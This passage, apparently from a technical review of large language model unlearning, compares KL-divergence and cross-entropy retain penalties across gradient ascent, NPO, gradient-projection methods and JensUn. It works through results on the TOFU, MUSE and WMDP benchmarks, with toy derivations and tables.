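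1 = 0.5 · λ · s, so s = 2/λ

Under NPO with β = 1, the forget loss is 2 · log(1 + e^(−s)), and training settles where

2 / (1 + e^s) = 0.5 · λ · s

If we replace the KL penalty with a cross-entropy penalty that has the same quadratic part plus a linear term of 0.1 · s per unit of λ, the balance for gradient ascent (GA) becomes 1 = λ · (0.5 · s + 0.1).

| Forget loss | Retain penalty | Drift at λ = 1 | Drift at λ = 10 |
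|---|---|---|---|
| GA | KL | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| NPO | KL | 1.04 | 0.18 |
| GA | Cross-entropy, linear term resists | 1.8 | 0 |
| NPO | Cross-entropy, linear term resists | 0.93 | 0 |
| GA | Cross-entropy, linear term helps | 2.2 | 0.4 |

A drift of 2 makes the forget text about seven times less probable, while a drift of 0.2 lowers its probability by only 18%. Raising λ from 1 to 10 under the KL penalty makes GA and NPO behave almost the same, because training stops before NPO's weight has faded much. A heavy KL penalty can therefore make the choice of forget loss look unimportant because the model has hardly forgotten anything.

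Under KL, the model always moves at least a little because the penalty's slope is zero at the start. Cross-entropy can create a threshold that the forget loss's push must exceed before forgetting begins. At λ = 10, its linear term has a slope of 1, which exactly cancels GA's push, so forgetting never begins. NPO has the same threshold because its initial push is the same. When the linear term instead pushes in the same direction as the forget loss, the model drifts even without a forget loss, to s = 0.2 here. A retain loss also caused drift in Yao and colleagues' BookCorpus baseline, where cross-entropy alone substantially changed two of the three models.

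### The gradient-effect study

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tried to measure how strongly each penalty protects the model during real training. Their *gradient effect* is a dot product of two gradients with respect to the model's weights:

gradient effect at step t = (gradient of the prediction loss on test data) · (gradient of the unlearning objective)

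A small step of gradient descent changes the test loss by about minus the learning rate times this number, so the step improves the model's predictions on the test data if the number is positive and worsens them if it is negative. Good unlearning should give a strongly negative value on the forget set and a value of zero or more on everything else.

They computed this value at each step on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, over five epochs (about 60 steps). Under GA, the value on the forget set fell from about zero to −350,000, mostly between steps 20 and 40, and the value on other data fell with it by a similar or greater amount. NPO's values were much smaller and settled sooner, but they were still negative on the retained data, so the damage kept accumulating.

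The study then added one of three penalties to NPO: cross-entropy, KL to the original model, or a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations. It used no separate retain weight, so λ was effectively 1. The activation penalty was unstable. The other two helped retention, KL more than cross-entropy, so the study recommends KL as the default.

KL's better result is somewhat surprising because the test loss in the formula is itself a cross-entropy. When the retain batch and the test data match, the cross-entropy penalty contributes the dot product of a gradient with itself, which can't be negative. KL contributes nothing at the first step, so its advantage must appear after the model has drifted from the original.

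That makes the result harder to interpret. A large positive value could mean that the penalty protects the model well, or that the model already has a lot of damage to repair. Each penalty also has its own training run, so by step 30 the comparison is between two different models. Comparing what the models could still do at the end would be more convincing, but the study's later benchmark tables don't allow this because every method in them uses KL.

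Wang, Zhou and colleagues admit several limits. Their derivation sums up the curvature of the loss along the training path in a matrix and assumes that this matrix acts about equally in every direction. Without that assumption, they would have to estimate second derivatives, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. They also concede that prediction loss may be a poor measure of what a model knows. Because the step-by-step analysis took so much compute, they ran it on only one task and one model. The approximation also describes plain gradient descent, while their benchmark runs use AdamW.

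### Why gradient ascent can still dominate

In the same study's benchmarks, a KL penalty failed to hold back GA on TOFU's 5% and 10% tasks, where utility fell to zero on both Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, a much smaller model. On the 1% task, where five epochs amount to far fewer steps, Llama-2-7B kept a utility of 0.54, down from 0.63 before unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for GA with retain cross-entropy, where the GA term tends to dominate the updates.

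Part of the explanation is that the toy model's KL penalty is too strong at large drifts. A real KL penalty doesn't keep growing quadratically, because its gradient on each score is bounded. Suppose the slope of the toy penalty rises as before but levels off at 0.8. At λ = 1, GA's push of 1 is then always stronger than the penalty's pull towards the original model, so the drift grows without end instead of settling at 2. NPO still settles at 1.04, where the slope is only 0.52, and GA at λ = 10 still settles at 0.2. The same retain weight can therefore be large enough to limit the drift under NPO but not under GA.

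The relative lengths of the two gradients matter as well. Let g_f be the gradient of the forget loss and g_r the gradient of the retain loss, and suppose the cosine of the angle between them is −0.4. With λ = 1 the optimiser follows g_f + g_r, and the retain loss rises, to first order, whenever

g_f · g_r + |g_r|² < 0, which means |g_f| > 2.5 · |g_r|

When the cosine between the forget and retain gradients is −0.4, a step on the combined loss raises the loss on the retained data once the forget gradient is more than two and a half times as long as the retain gradient. That cosine is realistic. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, measured exactly that average over 100 steps of GA with retain cross-entropy on WMDP's cybersecurity task. The combined gradient had an average cosine of 0.50 with the forget gradient and 0.42 with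 the retain gradient, so the forget loss influenced the direction of the step only slightly more than the retain loss did. General ability held up fairly well, with MMLU at 55.6 against 59.8 before unlearning. On the biosecurity task, the same loss left MMLU at 25.1, which is chance level.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trace GA's dominance to a factor of 1/p in its gradient, where p is the probability of a forget token. Since

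∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p

the factor grows as the token becomes less probable, and in their runs it passed 10¹⁷ at around step 30. That number exaggerates the push. The gradient of p with respect to the scores shrinks in proportion to p, which cancels the 1/p and leaves the steady push near 1 described in the first section.

Weighted gradient ascent (GA) multiplies each token's term by p^α, where p is the token's probability, so the push to forget a token weakens as its probability falls. With the KL penalty unchanged, weighted GA kept Llama-2-7B's utility at 0.64 on the 5% task, where plain GA had reduced it to zero. But its forget quality, which measures closeness to a retrained model, was lower than plain GA's.

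### Removing the conflict from each step

Another approach keeps both losses and changes how the optimiser combines their gradients. In Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU), Wang, Wang and colleagues look for the update closest to the forget gradient that doesn't raise the retain loss, to first order. If g_f · g_r is zero or positive, the forget gradient is left alone. If it is negative, the update becomes

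g_f + κ · g_r, where κ = −(g_f · g_r) / |g_r|²

Gradient projection subtracts the part of the forget gradient that points against the retain gradient. The result is the usual weighted sum of the forget and retain gradients, with weight κ on the retain gradient. The method recalculates κ at every step as the smallest weight that stops the step from damaging the retain batch. If the cosine between the two gradients is −0.4 and the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, κ is 4.

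GRU always computes its reference gradient g_r from retain cross-entropy, even when the loss it is correcting already includes a KL penalty. The KL gradient would be a poor reference because it is zero at the start and so gives no direction to protect. GRU averages g_r over recent steps to reduce noise from small batches, and it clips the length of the final update.

On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, GRU raised the utility of GA without any retain penalty from 0.00 to 0.52. Clipping alone left it at 0.00, so the gain came from the projection. Results elsewhere were weaker. On WMDP, adding GRU to GA with retain cross-entropy raised MMLU only from 25.9 to 30.0, compared with 58.1 for the original model. The first-order guarantee covers only small steps and the retain text in the recent batches. Under one of the paper's theorems, GRU still reaches a local optimum of the forget loss unless the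 two gradients become exactly opposed, but the theorem assumes that the forget loss has a lower bound, and GA's doesn't.

Xiao and colleagues propose two methods that favour retention more strongly. The first adapts PCGrad, a technique for training one model on several tasks. It applies the same projection separately to each module of the network, then adds the retain gradient. The second, Sign-Align Gradient Optimization (SAGO), works on individual weights. It uses the forget gradient where the two gradients have the same sign and the retain gradient where the signs differ, so no weight moves against the retain gradient.

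This example compares the rules on a network with three weights, a forget gradient of (2, −6, 1) and a retain gradient of (1, 2, 1). In the last two columns, a positive number means the step lowers that column's loss.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Dot product with retain gradient | Dot product with forget gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | (3, −4, 2) | −3 | 32 |
| GRU | (3.5, −3, 2.5) | 0 | 27.5 |
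| PCGrad, treating all three weights as one module | (4.5, −1, 3.5) | 6 | 18.5 |
| SAGO | (2, 2, 1) | 7 | −7 |

Here SAGO reverses the forgetting because the gradients conflict on the weight that matters most for forgetting. SAGO's rule allows this, but it was not typical in Xiao and colleagues' measurements, since SAGO's updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the forget gradient, compared with 0.29 for PCGrad and 0.50 for the plain sum.

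Their results on WMDP's biosecurity task, with Zephyr-7B and Wikipedia text as the retain set, were much better than the plain sum's. All the runs below use retain cross-entropy. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that leaves out the original model and divides the log-likelihood by text length.

| Forget loss | MMLU, plain sum | MMLU, PCGrad | MMLU, SAGO | WMDP-Bio accuracy (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
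| GA | 25.1 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 24.7, 24.5, 26.0 |
| NPO | 38.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 30.5, 32.9, 30.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.7 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 26.1, 28.7, 28.2 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the shape of the gradients matters more than the balance between the losses, but their results only partly support this. In the example above, the PCGrad step is the same as the step from a plain sum with λ = 2.5. When they applied the projection to the whole network, which amounts to choosing a new λ at each step, MMLU under GA rose from 25.1 to 51.0. Projecting module by module added 2.0 points, and SAGO added another 1.1. Most of the gain therefore came from a retain weight that adapts during training. They adjusted the fixed weights mainly to match the methods' forgetting scores, so a plain sum with a well-chosen larger λ might have done better than their baseline.

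### Whether the choice of penalty still matters

Xiao and colleagues used only cross-entropy as the retain loss, so their experiments don't show how KL divergence compares. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran NPO with each penalty, with and without GRU. In the table, forget quality is the natural logarithm of TOFU's p-value, so zero is best and the usual threshold of 0.05 corresponds to −3.0.

| Model and task | Utility, KL | Utility, cross-entropy | Forget quality, KL | Forget quality, cross-entropy |
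|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.509 | 0.526 | −10.4 | −11.9 |
| with GRU | 0.559 | 0.567 | −10.4 | −8.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.311 | 0.475 | −9.4 | −12.6 |
| with GRU | 0.448 | 0.500 | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.363 | 0.400 | −11.9 | −12.4 |
| with GRU | 0.383 | 0.451 | −0.04 | −9.5 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.344 | 0.403 | −17.2 | −19.8 |
| with GRU | 0.365 | 0.412 | −3.2 | −7.7 |

Cross-entropy gave higher utility in all eight comparisons, which goes against the gradient-effect study's advice to default to KL. TOFU's utility score somewhat favours cross-entropy because it includes the probability of the right answers about retained authors, which cross-entropy trains directly. KL gave better forget quality in seven of the eight comparisons.

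GRU narrowed the utility gap between the penalties in three of the four settings, most on Llama-2-7B's 10% task, where the gap fell from 0.164 to 0.052. On Phi-1.5's 5% task, the gap nearly doubled, and the difference in forget quality went from negligible to very large. These results suggest that projection made the choice of penalty matter less on the larger model but not on the smaller one. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues tuned GRU's clipping separately for some methods, so part of these differences may come from tuning. The KL runs with GRU also use both penalties, because the projection relies on cross-entropy, and this may account for some of the narrowing.

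### Bounded losses on both sides

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, reduce the conflict by making the forget loss gentler at the start. Their method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for both the forget and the retain loss. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69). It trains the model to answer "No idea" on the forget set and penalises divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

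The main argument concerns the size of the gradients at the start of training. Let r be the probability the model gives to the next token of the refusal. Singh and colleagues prove that the absolute values of the gradient with respect to the logits, summed over the vocabulary, total 2(1 − r) for the KL loss and r(1 − r) · log((1 + r)/r) for the Jensen–Shannon loss.

| Probability of the refusal token | KL forget gradient | Jensen–Shannon forget gradient |
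|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

When a model can answer a factual question, it gives "No idea" very little probability, so the gradient of the KL forget loss starts close to its maximum of 2. The KL retain gradient starts at zero and reaches 2 only when the prediction has moved entirely onto other tokens. With equal weights, the retain gradient can't match the forget gradient until the model has drifted a long way. The gradient of the Jensen–Shannon forget loss starts at almost zero and never exceeds about 0.31, so the retain gradient can match it after only a small drift. Singh and colleagues measured these gradients during training and found them roughly balanced under JensUn. Under KL, the forget gradient was much larger early on, and the quality of the model's answers fell and didn't recover.

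The problem of a large initial gradient is worst for losses that train towards a refusal. GA has the same gradient formula, 2(1 − p), but its p is the probability of the forget text, so its gradient starts small on text the model has memorised. On text the model has not memorised, such as WMDP's biology papers, the gradient should be large from the first step.

To test JensUn, Singh and colleagues built a set of 100 forget questions about five historical events, including the 1883 Krakatoa eruption and the Cod Wars. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question. *Win rate* compares the unlearned model's answers to general instructions with the original's, so 0.5 means equal quality. These are results for Llama-3.2-3B:

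| Method | Forget accuracy | Accuracy on related questions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 0.50 |
| GA with retain cross-entropy | 2.0 | 46.8 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 0.27 |
| KL losses | 1.0 | 51.3 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.48 |

JensUn also held up better against further training on unrelated facts, which was meant to bring the knowledge back. This training restored 3% of the forgotten answers in models that had gone through 400 steps of unlearning with JensUn, and 43% in models that had gone through 400 steps with the KL losses.

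JensUn differs from GA and NPO in its forget target as well as its losses, so these results don't isolate the effect of the retain penalty. Judging by the formulas, the improvement probably comes mostly from the forget side. Both the Jensen–Shannon and KL retain penalties have zero gradient at the start. At small drifts the Jensen–Shannon penalty is about a quarter of the KL penalty, so replacing KL with it in the retain term alone would do roughly what dividing λ by four does. After a collapse in which a junk token has reached a probability of 0.999, the Jensen–Shannon penalty's gradient on that token's score is about 0.003, compared with about 1 for forward KL.

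## Head-to-head comparisons at a fixed retain weight

The simplest way to compare the two penalties is to unlearn twice with the same forget loss, data and retain weight but a different penalty. TOFU and MUSE both have pairs of runs like this for GA and NPO. The KL penalty keeps more utility in the MUSE paper's own runs, but on TOFU cross-entropy mostly does as well or better.

### The TOFU runs

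Maini and colleagues added each penalty to GA, with equal weight on both terms, and trained Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 for five epochs. On the 1% task, the models kept their utility but didn't forget. Forget quality never rose above 0.01 on Llama-2-7B or 0.001 on Phi-1.5, and training for ten epochs didn't raise any baseline above 0.05. On the 5% and 10% tasks, utility fell severely with either penalty. Some models began to write gibberish after two epochs, including a Llama-2-7B model trained with GA and the KL penalty, whose answer to a question about an author's future broke down into "running running running".

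Maini and colleagues conclude that a retain term helps, since gradient difference did better than GA alone, but they don't rank the two penalties. They describe an odd path for gradient difference, in which utility dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then slowly recovered while forget quality decayed. They attribute this to the method having to balance forget and retain data. But GA with KL has to balance both too, and they don't report the same path for it. The only other baseline that followed this path trains the model to say it doesn't know the answer, and it also uses retain cross-entropy. The result of a cross-entropy run may therefore depend heavily on when training stops.

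Zhang and colleagues ran a fuller comparison on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They trained GA and NPO alone, with cross-entropy, or with KL, for ten epochs with five random seeds. Every term in the GA combinations had a weight of 1, and the default NPO combinations appear to have used the same weights.

On the 1% task, all three versions of NPO reached near-perfect forget quality and kept about as much utility as the baselines. On the 5% task, only the NPO versions had forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, NPO with cross-entropy, unlike NPO with KL, kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility, and no other method did both. NPO with cross-entropy was also the only method above 0.05 when the forget set grew to 20% and 30% of the data. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001, which fails the test but is still much higher than that of the other methods.

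Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates and sentence structure of the answers, while NPO removes specific facts. A retrained model also answers forget questions fluently but wrongly, so a model trained with both losses would resemble it. This explains why a retain term can improve forgetting as well as utility, but not why cross-entropy beats KL, since the original model's predictions contain the same templates.

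The size of the gap is hard to judge from their plots, which show each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. A developer without a retrained model couldn't find that epoch. The plots also average forget quality over the five seeds, which can mislead because forget quality is a p-value. If one seed scores 0.3 and the other four score zero, the mean is 0.06, which passes even though four seeds failed.

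The 10% result also didn't hold up in later GRU experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues on the same task, where NPO did not come close to 0.05 with either penalty. Both groups found that cross-entropy protects utility better, but they disagree on whether the model forgets.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports a third set of TOFU results, using different metrics. Its utility score is the harmonic mean of TOFU's usual measures and three others, including the diversity of the words in an answer. Its *forget efficacy* score combines five measures on the forget questions, also including diversity, and uses no retrained model. The original model scores about 76 on utility and 3 on forget efficacy.

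| Task and forget loss | Utility, cross-entropy | Utility, KL | Forget efficacy, cross-entropy | Forget efficacy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, GA | 66.6 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| 1%, NPO | 64.1 | 64.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| 5%, GA | 29.3 | 20.1 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 5%, NPO | 56.6 | 57.7 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| 10%, GA | 50.3 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| 10%, NPO | 56.6 | 57.0 | 73.0 | 70.4 |

GA's near-zero forget efficacy on the larger tasks probably doesn't mean that the model remembered the authors. A model that repeats one word scores almost zero on diversity, which pulls the harmonic mean towards zero.

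The two penalties perform almost equally with NPO and with most of the other losses in the paper. It pairs both penalties with six forget losses on three tasks, and in 15 of the 18 pairs the two utility scores are within 1.4 points of each other. The exceptions are GA at 5% and 10% and, at 10%, a loss that trains the model to say it doesn't know. With that last loss, utility fell to 5.3 with cross-entropy and 7.5 with KL.

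On TOFU, the two penalties should perform about equally, because the original model can almost recite the retain text and their gradients are therefore nearly the same. A large difference between them is a little suspicious and may come from something else in the set-up.

The same paper also tested unlearning on real people whom the model already knew well. It measured utility on questions about comparable people and on four general exams.

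| Method | Comparable people | Average of four exams | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.4 | 58.0 | 36.8 |
| GA with cross-entropy | 21.8 | 44.2 | 65.7 |
| GA with KL | 43.7 | 38.7 | 0.0 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 21.4 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| NPO with KL | 27.3 | 47.6 | 72.1 |

The KL penalty preserved more performance on the comparable people, who resemble the retain set, while cross-entropy preserved slightly more on the exams. Which penalty preserves more can therefore depend on the test, even for the same pair of models.

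### The MUSE runs

Lee and colleagues ran GA and NPO with each penalty on both MUSE corpora, using the same learning rate and batch size throughout. They don't state a retain weight, and seem to have added the forget loss and the penalty without weighting either. Both forget losses scored zero on utility without a penalty, so the table gives only the results with one.

| Corpus and model | Epoch chosen | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Privacy leakage | Utility |
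|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News, GA with cross-entropy | 7 | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| News, GA with KL | 10 | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| News, NPO with cross-entropy | 10 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| News, NPO with KL | 10 | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Books, original | | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
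| Books, retrained | | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books, GA with cross-entropy | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Books, GA with KL | 5 | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| Books, NPO with cross-entropy | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| Books, NPO with KL | 4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |

KL preserves more utility than gradient descent on retained data in all four pairs. On news, it also leaves much of the text in the model. GA with KL lowers knowledge memory only from 63.9 to 50.2, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model, and its verbatim memory is still above the retrained model's.

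On news, GA with cross-entropy and GA with KL have equally bad privacy leakage, with opposite signs. Privacy leakage is the relative difference between the attack's AUC on the unlearned model and its AUC on the retrained one. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random forget passage above a random unseen one. Lee and colleagues report an AUC of 0.47 for the retrained model, which is close to chance, so privacy leakage on news can range from −100 to about +113. GA with cross-entropy scores 108.1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.98, because the loss on the forget articles is abnormally high. GA with KL scores −96.1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.02, because that loss is still abnormally low. In both cases, an attacker who knows whether to look for high or low loss can tell a forget article from an unseen one about 98% of the time.

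The scale works differently on books. Models that have lost the novels entirely, such as GA alone, still score about −25, which nominally means under-unlearning. This is probably because a model with no grasp of the text has an AUC near 0.5, while the retrained model's AUC is higher (about 0.67, given a score of −25). Lee and colleagues warn that differences between the forget and held-out texts can move the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5. If that happened here, the −26.5 for GA with cross-entropy is weak evidence about privacy.

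KL's better result is on Books. With KL, both forget losses come close to the retrained model on verbatim memory (16.0 and 17.0 against 14.3) and fairly close on knowledge memory. These runs have two to three and a half times the utility of the cross-entropy runs, which erased both kinds of memory along with most of the model's knowledge of the wiki articles that make up the retain set.

However, the runs had very different lengths. At the reported batch size and passage length, an epoch on books is about 17 steps, so GA with cross-entropy trained for about 17 steps and GA with KL for about 84. If utility under cross-entropy collapses and then partly recovers here, as it did on TOFU, stopping after one epoch would leave it near its lowest point.

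### What the stopping rule does

The runs differ in length because the stopping rule ends each one once its utility falls below the retrained model's, or at the tenth epoch if that never happens. On news, the original model's utility is only 0.2 points above this threshold, so a slightly larger drop should end the run. On books, it is 7.6 points below the threshold, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop almost every run after one epoch.

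The chosen epochs don't fit this rule well. For GA with KL to reach epoch 5 on books, its utility would have to stay at 74.5 or above for four epochs, well above the utility of the model that the penalty pulls it towards. On news, three of the four runs went to epoch 10 and ended between 40.5 and 45.4. Under the rule, each would have to stay above 55.0 for nine epochs and then lose about ten points or more in the last one. That is possible for one run but unlikely for three. Lee and colleagues may have chosen the epochs differently from how they describe.

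Even applied exactly, the rule would make the comparison harder to interpret. It selects a model just after its utility has failed the test, and with only about 12 steps per epoch on news, utility can fall a long way between checks. A run whose penalty slows the damage also trains for longer, so two runs in the same table can differ in both penalty and training time.

The threshold on books may be partly noise. Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals for utility overlap, at 59.6 to 73.8 for the original model and 68.4 to 80.0 for the retrained model. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports the reverse order, with 69.1 for the original model and 68.7 for the retrained model. If the retrained model's lead is real, the original model is a poor target for the KL penalty on books. But the KL runs ended at 37.2 and 44.6, far below both models, so the target's quality can't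 have limited them.

All these MUSE numbers come from the revision of 14 July 2024, the latest preprint that Lee and colleagues posted before presenting the paper at ICLR in April 2025. The text of that revision seems to describe an older set of results than the table. It says that NPO with cross-entropy loses all its utility, but the table gives 40.5 on news and 22.8 on books. It also puts the smallest loss of utility at 24.2%, although NPO with KL lost only 17.4% on news.

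The paper also reports training times on eight GPUs. GA took 6.05 seconds per step with cross-entropy and 7.58 with KL, while NPO took 7.59 and 9.11. KL therefore adds about 1.5 seconds per step, or 20% to 25%, slightly more than the one-sixth expected from counting forward passes.

### The same pairs in 2026

Three papers from 2026 re-ran these pairs on MUSE. One is the attention-smoothing paper. The other two study *quantization*, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. They are *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. Both tested the unlearned models at full precision before rounding them, so their full-precision results can be compared with those of Lee and colleagues.

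These comparisons are not clean tests at a fixed retain weight. Abitante and colleagues searched for the best weight between 0.1 and 300 for each method. The other quantization study chose from 1, 3, 5 and 10, and on news it selected 5 for GA with KL and 1 for GA with cross-entropy. The attention-smoothing paper's main text doesn't give the weight for its baselines. The table shows the news results at full precision.

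| Study | Forget loss | Knowledge memory, cross-entropy | Knowledge memory, KL | Utility, cross-entropy | Utility, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GA | 31.0 | 50.2 | 27.3 | 44.8 |
| | NPO | 54.6 | 49.0 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* | GA | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| | NPO | 54.3 | 56.2 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| Abitante and colleagues | GA | 57.0 | 63.1 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
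| | NPO | 52.1 | 45.8 | 48.9 | 48.1 |
| *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* | GA | 28.9 | 27.1 | 34.2 | 23.1 |
| | NPO | 46.1 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 33.3 |

KL gives higher utility in three of the eight pairs and cross-entropy in five, although both models collapsed in one of those five. Utility varies more between papers than between penalties. For GA with KL on news, it is 44.8, 0.0, 52.1 or 23.1, depending on the paper.

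Knowledge memory and utility tend to rise and fall together in this table, partly because Lee and colleagues split the BBC articles into forget and retain sets at random. The two sets of questions are therefore of the same kind, and a model can do better on one than on the other only by separating individual articles. The retrained model does this, and its utility is 21.9 points above its knowledge memory. In the sixteen unlearned models, the difference ranges from −14.1 to +5.3, and none of them has learned to separate the articles with either penalty. In each of the four studies, one penalty does better on this difference with GA and the other does better with NPO.

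The spread is even wider on books. GA with cross-entropy had a utility of 10.7 for Lee and colleagues, 0.0 in the attention-smoothing paper and 68.7 for Abitante and colleagues, whose model lost all its verbatim memory of the novels and almost none of its utility. With KL, the same three studies got 37.2, 0.0 and 62.1. For NPO, the two newest of these studies found almost no difference between the penalties. The attention-smoothing paper got 61.4 with either one, and Abitante and colleagues got 60.1 with cross-entropy and 60.3 with KL.

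Reported scores differ even for the original model. Lee and colleagues give it a knowledge memory of 59.4 on books, while both *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* and Abitante and colleagues measure 47.1. The released model or questions may differ slightly from those in the paper. This discrepancy supports the argument in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) that fragmented methods and inconsistent metrics make unlearning results hard to compare.

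The attention-smoothing paper provides some support for KL, with two forget losses that Lee and colleagues didn't test. SimNPO, the variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model, kept a utility of 52.0 on news with KL and 42.8 with cross-entropy, at almost the same knowledge memory (60.7 and 60.0). The gap was wider on books, 68.1 against 51.6, but the KL run retained nearly all of the original model's knowledge of the novels. The paper's own method also kept more utility with KL, by 6.0 points on news and 3.6 on books.

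Abitante and colleagues also trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its weights. On books, GA kept a utility of about 62 with either penalty, but knowledge memory was 37.7 with cross-entropy and 0.0 with KL. With NPO, KL again led to more forgetting (26.5 against 36.6), but utility was much lower (41.8 against 59.7). KL was therefore the harsher penalty here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' runs.

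Rounding the weights to 4 bits nearly removes the difference between the two penalties on news. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, the utility gap between cross-entropy and KL shrank from 11.1 points to 1.9 under GA and from 5.3 points to 0.6 under NPO. All four models recovered much of what they had forgotten, with knowledge memory between 50.1 and 53.7, close to the rounded original model's 54.4. In these runs, the two penalties differ mostly in weight changes too small to survive the rounding.

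### Does preserving more make KL better?

KL preserves more utility than cross-entropy in Lee and colleagues' table, and also with SimNPO and attention smoothing. This doesn't show that KL is the better penalty in general, because the advantage is absent for NPO on TOFU's 10% task in both Zhang and colleagues' and Wang, Wang and colleagues' runs. In the 2026 news results, it appears in only one of the six GA and NPO pairs.

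The choice of benchmark may bias the comparison. TOFU's utility score somewhat favours cross-entropy, but MUSE's doesn't, because MUSE uses separate texts for the penalty and the utility questions.

Setting λ = 1 for both penalties also doesn't make them equally strong, because only cross-entropy has a nonzero gradient at the first step. Their scales can differ too. Lee and colleagues describe their KL penalty only in words. If their code sums the divergence over a 2,048-token passage instead of averaging it, the penalty is 2,048 times as strong at the same λ.

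The loss-landscape study used a KL weight of 5 with GA on news and trained for ten epochs at Lee and colleagues' learning rate. It ended with about half their utility, although a larger KL weight should preserve more utility. Either the two groups' KL terms have different scales or another setting, such as the batch size, differs.

A single result for each penalty doesn't show which one offers the better trade-off. GA with KL on news looks much like GA with cross-entropy stopped part-way. Draw a straight line from the original model (knowledge memory 63.9, utility 55.2) to the model after GA with cross-entropy (31.0 and 27.3). At a knowledge memory of 50.2, where the KL run ended, the line gives a utility of

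55.2 − 27.9 × (63.9 − 50.2) / 32.9 = 43.6

The KL run scored 44.8, which is 17.5 points above cross-entropy and almost exactly the lead one would expect from forgetting less. On verbatim memory it scored 27.4, a little better than the 36.1 that a straight-line trade-off would predict. Real trade-offs may not be linear, so this doesn't show that the two penalties are equivalent. Testing that would take several runs of each at different weights, as Zhang and colleagues did for NPO with cross-entropy alone.

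The case for KL is stronger with NPO on news, where it has lower knowledge memory and higher utility than cross-entropy. But its verbatim memory is 26.9, against 1.2 for cross-entropy. A publisher who wants the model to stop reproducing articles would choose cross-entropy, and a developer who mainly cares about preserving the model's other abilities would choose KL. Neither helps someone who wants to hide that the articles were in the training data.

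Finally, few of the comparisons repeat training runs. Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't cover the randomness of training. Even without that randomness, the intervals for NPO's utility on news overlap (34.7 to 46.2 with cross-entropy, 39.8 to 51.1 with KL), though those for GA don't. Only Zhang and colleagues averaged over several seeds, and the 2026 papers report one number per setting.

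*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* shows that a setting unrelated to the retain penalty can change which penalty scores higher. Its method adds rounding noise to a small share of the weights during training. On books, it uses the same weight and number of epochs for both penalties. With GA, utility was 30.3 for cross-entropy and 25.9 for KL when the noise covered 0.5% of the weights, 40.7 and 40.0 at 0.1%, and 21.5 and 35.7 at 0.05%. Cross-entropy was ahead at the first two settings and far behind at the third, and its utility varied by up to 19 points across the three.

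## What changes when the retain weight is tuned

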